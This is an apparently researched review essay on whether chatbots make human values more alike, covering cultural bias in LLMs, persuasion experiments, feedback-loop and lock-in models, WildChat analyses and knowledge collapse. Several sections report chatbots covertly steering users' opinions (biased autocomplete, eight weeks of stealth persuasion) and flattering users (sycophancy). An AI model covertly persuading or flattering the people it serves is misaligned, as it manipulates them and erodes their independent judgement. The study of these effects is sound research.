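*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of LLMs*, a 2024 *PNAS Nexus* article reviewed in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave answers typical of Western Europe unless told to do otherwise. Prompts that named a culture brought the answers closer to survey results in over 70% of countries. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarizes an argument by University of Southern California researchers, who describe the outlook of language models as Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. They say the models stress individual freedom and fairness more than tradition, authority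 and community.

### How stable the measurements are

Changing the language of a questionnaire has had a small effect on models' answers in recent tests. In Haslett and colleagues' study, asking in people's own language made a model's answers only about 0.04 more like theirs. Telling the model that it had their nationality had about the same effect. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' value scores in English and Chinese and found correlations of at least 0.954, where 1 is a perfect match. But the secular lean that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in freely written answers varied with the language. Language may matter more when a model writes at length than when it picks a number.

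How researchers question models also affects the results. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, rewording the prompts had a moderate effect on how models described their values but very little effect on their decisions. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested models on the World Values Survey in three languages. The results changed significantly depending on whether the model reasoned before answering, and on whether the researcher took its most probable answer or let it answer partly at random. Such choices can make a model look more or less like people than it is.

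Libovický also shows that matching people's average answers is not enough. People's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who condemns divorce may be more likely to condemn abortion. A model can come close to the average on each question without reproducing these relations, and its answers together would then not reflect any real person's outlook.

New versions have changed the models' refusal rates more than their answers. Agreement with Europeans changed by at most 0.04 between successive versions in the table, while the highest and lowest scores were 0.16 apart. Refusals more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and fell by more than half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

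The direction in which chatbots' expressed values lean is therefore better established than how far they lean. The same direction appears in ratings and written answers, and in models from different companies and countries. Testing whether users adopt these values requires experiments on people.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Much of the later research builds on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue in one group that social media was good for society, and in the other that it was bad.

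Participants with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion the other way. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the task took only six minutes on average.

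Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably shared the assistant's opinion said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably didn't share it.

The experiment shows what a biased assistant can do under favourable conditions. The researchers chose a strong slant on purpose, and a topic on which people were unlikely to have entrenched views. They did not test whether the new opinions lasted.

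The researchers doubt that the model simply convinced people with good arguments. If it had, its influence should have grown as people read more suggestions, but it was already visible in their first sentences. One alternative is that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. Someone who has just accepted a sentence praising social media may conclude that they like social media.

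A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, suggests that this is not the whole explanation either. It describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who did not. This was true even of people who accepted none of the suggestions, so they cannot have inferred their opinions from sentences they had accepted.

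PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect on users' views than a fixed list of similar points. Warning people that the AI could be wrong did not protect them from this effect. About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already selected the ideas they would consider. News organizations influence the public similarly by choosing which issues to cover. A writer could reject every suggestion that was false or that they disagreed with and still end up with a one-sided set of reasons. The researchers present this as an idea to test in future experiments, because their study was not designed to prove cause and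 effect.

### Moral judgements

Experiments on moral judgement come closer to measuring values than experiments on social media or voting rules, but the evidence is limited. Intelligibberish's blog post *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026) summarizes a study in which 53 people rated a set of moral scenarios. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their mind and four with a neutral chatbot.

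Participants' judgements moved 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations in the direction the persuasive chatbot argued for. These effects are very large, several times those that Jakesch and colleagues measured, and they were even larger two weeks later. But the study was small, and small studies often overestimate effects, so it needs repeating with many more people.

Even if the result holds up, it shows only that participants changed their verdicts on four scenarios. To show that their values changed, researchers would have to find that they also judged new scenarios involving the same principle differently. The chatbot was also trying to persuade participants. An ordinary chatbot could influence the moral judgement of someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with a sister, but it may have no fixed verdict to argue for.

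### Open argument and covert argument

The strongest evidence that AI can change opinions comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The study covers 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person arguing for it, then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who had helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

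The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

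AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and did so better than the number of accurate claims alone.

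People may also resist an AI's views less than they resist another person's. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought that an AI's position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing.

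Most of the effect of such conversations fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

A chatbot that covertly argues for a view during everyday use has much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

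| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Open persuasion worked in both studies, so they do not contradict each other. A chatbot that persuades covertly has to wait until the user raises the subject, and most people probably don't often chat about economic policy. It also has to fit its argument into answers about something else, so it cannot make dozens of claims the way the AI did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument.

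Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026) also points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in experiments have not visibly carried over to the real world. Small changes would be hard to see there, though, because so many other things influence opinion.

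Neither experiment measured the influence of an ordinary chatbot's own lean. In Velez and colleagues' study, the comparison group used an ordinary chatbot, so the comparison would not have shown whether that chatbot moved all its users in the same direction. Testing this would require adding a group that used no chatbot and asking about many issues on which models are known to lean. A slight lean that recurs in advice about work, family and religion could have a different cumulative effect from an argument about one policy.

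### When persuasion makes people more alike

A chatbot can be very persuasive without making people's opinions more alike. Thejaswi and colleagues' formula for writing style, (1 − λ)r + λq, also works for opinions if r is a person's existing opinion, q is the position the chatbot argues for and λ is the fraction of the distance the person moves towards it. If q is the same for everyone, the gaps between people shrink by the fraction λ, and the variance falls to (1 − λ)² of its original value. If q depends on the user, the gaps can shrink, stay the same or grow.

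Take two people who rate a policy at 20 and 80 out of 100, and let λ be 0.1.

| What the chatbot argues for | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same position for both (70) | 25 | 79 | 54 |
| Each person's existing view | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| A stronger form of each view (10 and 90) | 19 | 81 | 62 |
| The opposite of each view (80 and 20) | 26 | 74 | 48 |

The last row corresponds to the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' study and to Tomaino's experiments, in which the AI argued against each person's own view. A more effective covert argument could have brought supporters and opponents closer together without moving them towards any view that chatbots favour. The covert chatbot's small effect is therefore weak evidence about whether users converge on the models' own values.

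Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are closer to the first row, because the AI argued for the same position with everyone who discussed a given issue. But people move by different fractions, whereas the formula assumes they all move by the same one. Among participants who had opposed the statement they discussed, 48% supported it after talking with an AI. At that rate, an evenly divided population would end up with about three-quarters of its members on one side, while a unanimously opposed population would end up split almost in half.

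Some companies' chatbots are also more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Users of different chatbots could therefore change their views by different amounts even if all the chatbots argued for the same position.

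### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots can also flatter their users or agree with whatever they say, which researchers call sycophancy. A perfectly sycophantic chatbot would leave users' opinions as varied as before, as in the second row of the table. One that gave each user new arguments for their own side might push people further apart, as in the third row.

The evidence for the second possibility is mixed. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which chatbots tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that a chatbot could make them more confident. But two people can both become less sure about immigration and still disagree as much as before.

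A study in *Nature* tested something similar on about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Voters who spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported the other candidate moved almost four points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale. For chatbots that supported the voter's own candidate, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports little effect, while Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that they strengthened the voter's attitude further. Both descriptions could fit a small effect, which is likely anyway because a voter who already gives a candidate 95 points can add only five.

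These chatbots had instructions to argue for the user's side, which is not quite the same as everyday flattery. A chatbot that praises someone's judgement over hundreds of conversations might make them more certain in a way that one political chat does not. Flattery could also make people more receptive to a chatbot's other opinions. Wightman and colleagues mention that people's response to sycophancy can increase their trust in a model and its power to persuade them.

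Personalization helps to preserve differences between users only if the chatbot adapts its conclusions to them, because if it adapts only its arguments, everyone still moves towards the same position. Studies of persuasion have mostly tested personalized arguments, and found that they add little. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK in which tailoring messages to people's attitudes and backgrounds increased their persuasiveness much less than filling them with facts. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that neither tailored messages nor a dialogue with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. A chatbot could therefore move very different people towards one view without knowing much about them.

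Chatbots could also agree with users and still homogenize their views. A chatbot might go along with opinions a user states firmly but express its own leaning on matters the user has never thought about. People would then remain as divided as before over abortion or immigration, while their views on less familiar questions became more alike. Hackenburg and colleagues' results offer slight support for this. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But that lead is measured against humans arguing for the same thing, so the idea still needs a direct test.

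### The spread of values before and after chatbots

If chatbots are making the world's values more alike, they are countering an earlier trend. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used World Values Survey data to show that countries' values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. They diverged most on values that emphasize tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

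Given this baseline, researchers testing for homogenization would need to estimate how values would have changed without chatbots, as they do for words. If values kept diverging after 2022 but more slowly, chatbots might be slowing the divergence. Even if values diverged faster, chatbots might still be making them more alike, with politics or religion having a stronger opposite effect.

Comparisons between countries also miss the differences within them. The total variance of people's values is the sum of two parts:

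σ²_total = σ²_within + σ²_between,

where the first part is the average variance among people in the same country and the second is the variance of the countries' averages, with both weighted by population. Countries could move apart while the people in each became more alike. Social scientists disagree about which part matters more. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who defended the importance of nations ten years later.

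Jackson and Medvedev's data end in the year ChatGPT appeared, so they contain almost no trace of its influence. None of the studies described above measures whether any population's values have become more or less varied since then. The European Social Survey interviewed people in 2023 and 2024, but Wightman and colleagues used those answers to see whom the models resemble, not to compare the spread of Europeans' values with earlier years. Such a comparison would be a start, but to connect any change with chatbots, researchers would also need to know who uses them, and preferably to follow the same people for several years.

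Asking models about people's values is no substitute for surveying people. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on ten indicators from the World Values Survey in 40 countries. The models were good at placing countries where recent surveys put them but unreliable about how values had changed over time. In online surveys, some respondents may let a chatbot answer for them, which would make their answers look more alike even if their values were not.

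## The feedback loop between users and models

Chatbots learn from human text and human ratings. If they also change what people write and prefer, later chatbots will learn partly from people whom earlier ones have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback loop can make a whole population certain of something false. It supports the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations with ChatGPT.

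Experiments on words and opinions have mostly tested how chatbots influence users. The other half of the loop, in which users influence chatbots, matters if it does something that one-way influence cannot, such as making a small effect grow with each new version of the model.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Ann tells a chatbot her guess that a bridge is about 300 metres long. The chatbot learns from her and other users, and later gives her the same figure. If Ann takes this as independent confirmation, she becomes more confident, although the answer is partly based on her own guess. The chatbot then learns from her again, now that she sounds surer.

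Qiu and colleagues model this feedback loop mathematically. A group of N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number μ. In each round, every member takes a new measurement of μ, with some random error. Each person exchanges current estimates with the AI, but the people do not talk to each other.

Each belief consists of a best estimate and a precision, which measures confidence. Combining two independent beliefs means adding their precisions and averaging their estimates, weighted by precision. Before combining beliefs, the AI multiplies each person's precision by a weight λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's precision by a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 leaves the other side's precision unchanged, and a weight of 0.1 cuts it to a tenth.

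Let p(t) be the precision that comes from a member's own measurements after t rounds. It grows at a steady rate. If h(t) is a person's total precision and a(t) is the AI's, then

h(t+1) = p(t+1) + λ₂ a(t)

a(t+1) = p(t+1) + (N − 1)λ₁ h(t).

Putting the first equation into the second gives

a(t+2) = p(t+2) + (N − 1)λ₁ p(t+1) + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ a(t).

The last term is the AI's old confidence, which has travelled to the people and back. Each round trip multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches μ. The group locks in when

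(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The echo then grows exponentially, while measurements add precision at a steady rate. New evidence therefore counts for less and less, and errors in the early measurements become permanent.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the factor is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. At the threshold, the group still finds the true value but becomes far too confident, because its precision grows with the square of the number of rounds. Raising both weights to about 0.105 brings the factor to 1.1, and 100 round trips then multiply the original confidence by nearly 14,000. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider the condition easy to meet.

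### What the threshold depends on

Here, "false" means only that the group's final estimate is not exactly μ. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has zero probability of settling on μ, but not that it ends up far away. By their equations, when the factor is 1.1, the final estimate is about as accurate as an average of the first 42 rounds of measurements, which could be very close to μ. When the factor is 2, it is only about as accurate as an average of six rounds. More trust makes the group stop learning sooner, after which it can't correct any remaining error.

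The threshold also depends heavily on how the weight the AI gives each person changes with group size. If that weight stays the same, a large population passes the threshold almost automatically. But if the AI averages people's beliefs, each person's weight is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so users would have to give the AI's belief more weight than their own. The table shows how large λ₂ must be under three assumptions.

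| Weight the AI gives each person | λ₂ needed with 100 people | λ₂ needed with a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.1 | above 0.00001 |
| 1/√(N − 1) | above 0.1 | above 0.001 |
| 1/(N − 1) | above 1 | above 1 |

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that large groups may not automatically meet the condition, because trust tends to shrink as a group grows. For example, they say a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends. They do not estimate either weight for any real chatbot, so it is unclear whether actual users are above or below the threshold.

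An AI that has heard from 100 people with independent evidence should be more confident than any one of them, so averaging may not be the right description of how it combines their beliefs. The AI goes wrong only if it treats those beliefs as independent after it has influenced them.

The result also requires people to keep trusting the AI. Qiu and colleagues extend the proof to weights that differ between people and change slowly, as long as the combined factor stays above some number greater than 1. If people trusted the AI less when it contradicted their own measurements, the factor could drop below 1 and new evidence would start to count again. The researchers also mention fact-checking, and abilities that AI develops without learning from people, as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong these are.

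### When the AI only averages its users

In other mathematical models, such as Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writing style, the loop changes the styles or views people end up with without making anyone more confident. In their model, if the developer keeps retraining the LLM on the writers' output and all the writers conform to the LLM equally, its style eventually becomes the average of the styles the writers prefer.

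The two writers in the earlier example preferred to use "delve into" 2% and 30% of the time, and a fixed LLM raised their average from 16% to 22%. With retraining, the LLM's own rate drops from 40% to 16%, and the writers end up at 5.5% and 26.5%. They are 21 points apart, as they were with the fixed LLM, but their average returns to 16% because retraining has erased the LLM's original preference.

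People who conform less to an LLM's style have more influence on the retrained LLM, so they can shift the shared style without trying to. If the first writer ignored the LLM completely and the second moved halfway towards its style, the LLM and the writers' average would both settle at 11.3%.

Retraining can also affect how much writers differ from each other when some conform more than others. Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 such writers, who grew alike faster and ended up more alike with a retrained LLM than with a fixed one. Much more variety survived when each writer had a personal LLM that learned only from that writer. After 200 steps, the average difference between writers on the study's measure was 0.171 with these LLMs, compared with 0.057 when every personal LLM learned from the whole group.

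*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages the views of acquaintances and of an AI that learns from everyone. Everyone in the model comes to agree with or without the AI, so it cannot show whether AI makes people more alike. It does show how close their shared belief is to the average of all the original evidence.

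The outcome depends on how quickly the developer retrains the AI. People listen mostly to their own group, so a majority's views already have too much influence. An AI that is retrained quickly follows current beliefs closely and feeds this distortion back to everyone. When retraining is slow enough, some ways of weighting the two groups' data produce better results than having no AI, at every level of segregation and AI use in the analysis. When retraining is fast, practically none meet this demanding standard, though a developer who knew a particular society well might still find weights that helped there.

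If a majority is twice the size of the minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight in the training data makes the shared belief less accurate than it would be without AI. Using a separate AI for each topic improves accuracy on every topic, provided each AI learns from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic and that group relies on it most. Replacing these specialized AIs with one general AI reduces accuracy on at least one topic.

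### From facts to values

In the lock-in model, μ is a fact that everyone can measure, unlike whether tradition matters more than personal freedom. A population that agreed on an answer to that question would not be mistaken just because it agreed. For questions without an objective truth, Qiu and colleagues say the danger is convergence on harmful beliefs, and they give slavery and racism as examples.

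The risk of losing differences does carry over. Suppose that each person's measurements centre on a personal value instead of a shared μ. Above the threshold, the AI's growing confidence swamps these personal values and everyone ends up in the same place. Below it, some of the gap between any two people remains. By Qiu and colleagues' equations, the remaining fraction is

(1 − G) / (1 + λ₂), where G = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

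With 100 people, λ₁ = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.1, G is 0.5 and about 45% of the gap remains. If the AI learned nothing from people (λ₁ = 0), 91% would remain. The loop can therefore make people much more alike without reaching the threshold.

In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, retraining leaves the gap unchanged when everyone conforms equally, because writers give the LLM a fixed weight. In the lock-in model, people give more weight to an AI that has learned from more people, because it is more confident. Giving it more weight makes sense for factual questions, such as the length of a bridge, but this is much less certain for values, since someone can learn that most people approve of euthanasia without seeing that as a reason to approve of it.

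Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model values directly. The three Google DeepMind researchers imagine that everybody has a personal assistant, which keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and so do the values that suit them best. If those values drift at a constant speed, the user lags behind by

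(s + u) / (uw) steps,

where s is the strength of the assistant's pull, u is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast the user adapts to new circumstances. With the researchers' standard settings (s = 0.1, u = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. If the assistant updated a fifth as fast, the lag would be 120 steps.

Users may not notice when they and their assistant have both fallen out of date. In the model, people use an assistant more when it seems to share their values, so they keep using the outdated one. The researchers call this a trust trap, and flattery from the assistant makes it harder to escape. They propose assistants that update faster and influence users less when circumstances change.

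These assistants slow change without making people more alike, because each pulls its user towards that user's own past. In the model, people become more alike when they influence each other strongly or when a developer builds the same values into every assistant. Building in the same values weakens local subcultures even when people have little influence on each other.

Tomašev and colleagues assume that each group has a best set of values at any time, and that people do worse the further their values are from it. By that measure, someone who resists a popular but unjust change would count as poorly adapted. The researchers acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity and say they are not making ethical prescriptions.

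### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models in place of people. They used 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, as agents and gave them opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their views. In each round, every agent consulted an "authority" and then updated its opinion. The agents' instructions described the authority as an expert, but it was another copy of the same model and drew its opinions from the agents.

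The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations, and whether people will remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. Another model scored each opinion on a scale from 0 (one extreme position) to 1 (the opposite extreme). On all four topics, the opinions converged near one of the extremes, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the average started near 0.5, with agents on both sides. After 200 rounds, nearly all the agents were close to 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

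The instructions probably contributed to this. Agents had to state an opinion in fewer than ten words, take an "unambiguous stance", and avoid calling the issue complex. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions instead of combining them. A group that keeps picking from its own short, firm statements can easily lose the moderate ones, even if real people would have kept them.

The agents also received no new evidence between rounds, so the simulation could not test the threshold at which the echo outgrows new evidence. The main results do not include a comparison with an authority whose opinion stays fixed. Such an authority could also have drawn the agents together, so measuring the loop's added effect requires that comparison.

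Groups of AI agents may be a poor stand-in for people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants took turns revising stories. Groups made up only of AI lost variety, while groups that mixed people with AI kept a better balance between variety and creativity. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarized in mixed groups.

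### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered access to ChatGPT. It covers one year and contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users, some with GPT-3.5 and others with GPT-4. The researchers removed about 98,000 conversations that looked like automated use.

The researchers used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation", and arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. For their main analysis, they kept the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

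To measure the diversity of users' messages, they considered pairs of concepts chosen at random. For each pair, let s be the share of the whole tree that lies in the smallest branch containing both. If n is the number of items in the tree, diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of 1/s) / log n.

If two random concepts usually share only the root of the tree, s and D are both 1. If the tree has a million items and the smallest branch containing both concepts always holds a thousandth of them, D is 0.5.

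The researchers tested whether diversity fell over the year, and whether its trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. A downward turn would be consistent with the feedback loop, because the researchers expected each new version to have learned from more recent human data.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value-related concepts over the year | fell | rose |
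| All concepts over the year | fell | fell |
| Trend in value-related concepts at version changes | turned down (one change) | turned down (both changes) |

All of these results are statistically significant, but they differ in direction. If talking with chatbots generally narrowed what people discuss, value-related diversity should have fallen among GPT-3.5 users too. Qiu and colleagues doubt that the difference arose because people had started to use the two models for different tasks. They think some users may have explored more as they discovered what the chatbot could do.

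The breaks at version changes are more consistent, but not on every measure. At the later GPT-3.5 change, a simpler measure based on the mix of topics rose slightly, and two other measures fell by amounts that could be due to chance.

The site may also have had different users before and after a version change. To check this, the researchers looked at the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages over time, controlling for factors such as language and conversation length. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main one (p = 0.07).

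Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the breaks occurred. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden turn is some evidence that the new version caused it. But other things can change at the same time. Some users may have moved to other companies' chatbots, although the researchers see no reason they would do so just when the website changed versions. Light users who found the chatbot unhelpful may have left, which makes it hard to compare heavy users with light ones.

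Even if the new versions caused the breaks, the feedback loop may not be the reason. A new version might handle some requests better or refuse others, which would change what users ask about whether or not it had learned from them. None of the tests measures how much a version had learned from its users.

The analysis also measures which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. A user who argues for abortion and one who argues against it both add "abortion" to the list. The score would therefore stay the same if their opinions converged, but it would fall if everyone kept their opinions and talked about fewer subjects.

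A randomized experiment could separate these explanations. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users, and say companies with their own chatbots are better placed to run such tests. To isolate the loop's effect, a company could give some users a version trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical version trained without them.

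### A hub among 2,000 speakers

A chatbot's habits could also spread among people who never use it. Yakura and colleagues simulated how this might happen alongside their study of AI-favoured words in podcasts. The simulation has 2,000 speakers, each with about six neighbours, and two variants of a word. At first, 10% of the speakers prefer the variant that the chatbot will favour.

At each step, one speaker copies the choice of a random neighbour. In 0.5% of cases, the speaker instead makes a fresh choice, with a 10% chance of picking the favoured variant. After 100 rounds, the researchers add a hub that always uses the favoured variant and is an extra neighbour for 0.5%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the speakers. In a comparison run, the only speaker who never changes variant is an ordinary one with six neighbours.

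Over the next 300 rounds, the favoured variant spread much further with the hub than with the stubborn speaker. It also spread among people with no direct link to the hub, who copied it from others. Yakura suggested that "delve" might spread the same way, from ChatGPT users to their friends.

The researchers describe these results in words and a graph, but a rough calculation shows what they depend on. If anyone could meet anyone else, the variant's long-run share would be

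x = (εp₀ + c) / (ε + c),

where ε is how often speakers choose afresh, p₀ is the 10% chance of then picking the variant, and c is the chance that a speaker copies the hub at a given step.

| Speakers linked to the hub | Share if 0.5% of choices are fresh | Share if 5% are fresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21% | 11% |
| 2% | 43% | 15% |
| 5% | 63% | 21% |
| 10% | 77% | 29% |

The shares in the network itself would be somewhat lower, because people near the hub mostly meet others who have already picked up the variant. But the table shows that a hub with few links can dominate only if people rarely choose for themselves, and Yakura and colleagues did not use real speech to estimate how often that happens.

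The simulation covers only one direction of the loop, because the hub never learns from the speakers. If its developer retrained it on their speech, it would start closer to the minority's share and might stop using the variant before the variant spread. The simulated speakers also have no reason to avoid the hub's word, whereas real speakers seem to have started avoiding "delve" once they associated it with AI.

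### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

*Model collapse* is a decline in language models trained on other models' output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with first formalizing it, and lists three sources of error. The training sample may miss rare cases, the model may be unable to represent the full variety of the data, and training may not find the best version the model could represent.

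The first kind of error works much like the loss of variants in a small community of speakers. If one document in 1,000 contains a certain expression, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on a sample without the expression may never produce it, and if it doesn't, the next model cannot learn it from the first one's output. Rare expressions are therefore more likely to disappear than common ones.

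Lock-in can happen without such a decline. A chatbot could keep writing fluent and varied text while its users became more confident in the same opinion. Model collapse requires only that models learn from each other's text, so it can occur even if people don't change.

Developers can limit model collapse by including enough human writing in the training data. But Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent anchor if people have begun to talk like the models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) similarly distinguishes a loop in the data from a loop in people, where models shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. Filtering out AI-written text does not stop the second loop.

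The loop can even run without retraining, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article based on its list. An AI-text detector would find nothing because the writer wrote every sentence, but a chatbot that later retrieves the article would be reading its own answer. Writers who all relied on Google's top results had a similar effect, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

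Peterson, who introduced the term *knowledge collapse*, defines it as a progressive narrowing of the "set of information available to humans" (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). Obscure knowledge may still exist in libraries, but people stop looking for it because asking an AI is easier. This could happen even if AI never learned from its users, and even if people held very different opinions about the facts they still encountered.

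*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines an economic model in which people who work something out for themselves also add to what everyone knows. A doctor who works out a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and contributes a little to medicine. If an AI supplies the diagnosis, the patient may do just as well, but less is added to medical knowledge, and eventually the AI learns less too. In the model, knowledge collapses only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs.

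*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations of a shared archive such as Wikipedia. The archive kept growing and improving when AI wrote a moderate share of it and people balanced asking AI with studying on their own. When AI wrote most of it, or people relied too heavily on AI's answers, human skill collapsed first, then the archive, then the AI.

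People can also protect themselves by checking what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn for themselves, copy each other or copy an AI that followed the population's average. Easy copying did not leave the population better off in the long run, because copiers add no new knowledge and their information goes out of date. The population did benefit when people learned for themselves after copying something that failed.

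This works when failure is visible, as when a recipe fails or a program crashes. Someone who has absorbed a chatbot's view of what children owe their parents may never get such a signal.

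## Whether current model preferences could become permanent

A preference that today's chatbots share could last in two ways. People and new models could keep passing it on, as families pass on a religion, or someone with enough power could use AI to stop anyone from changing it. Philosophers who write about lock-in mostly worry about power, whereas the worry about chatbots making people more alike is mostly about gradual transmission.

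### Drift and enforcement

The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea of value lock-in with his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape only while it is hot, and he thinks it still is. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity.

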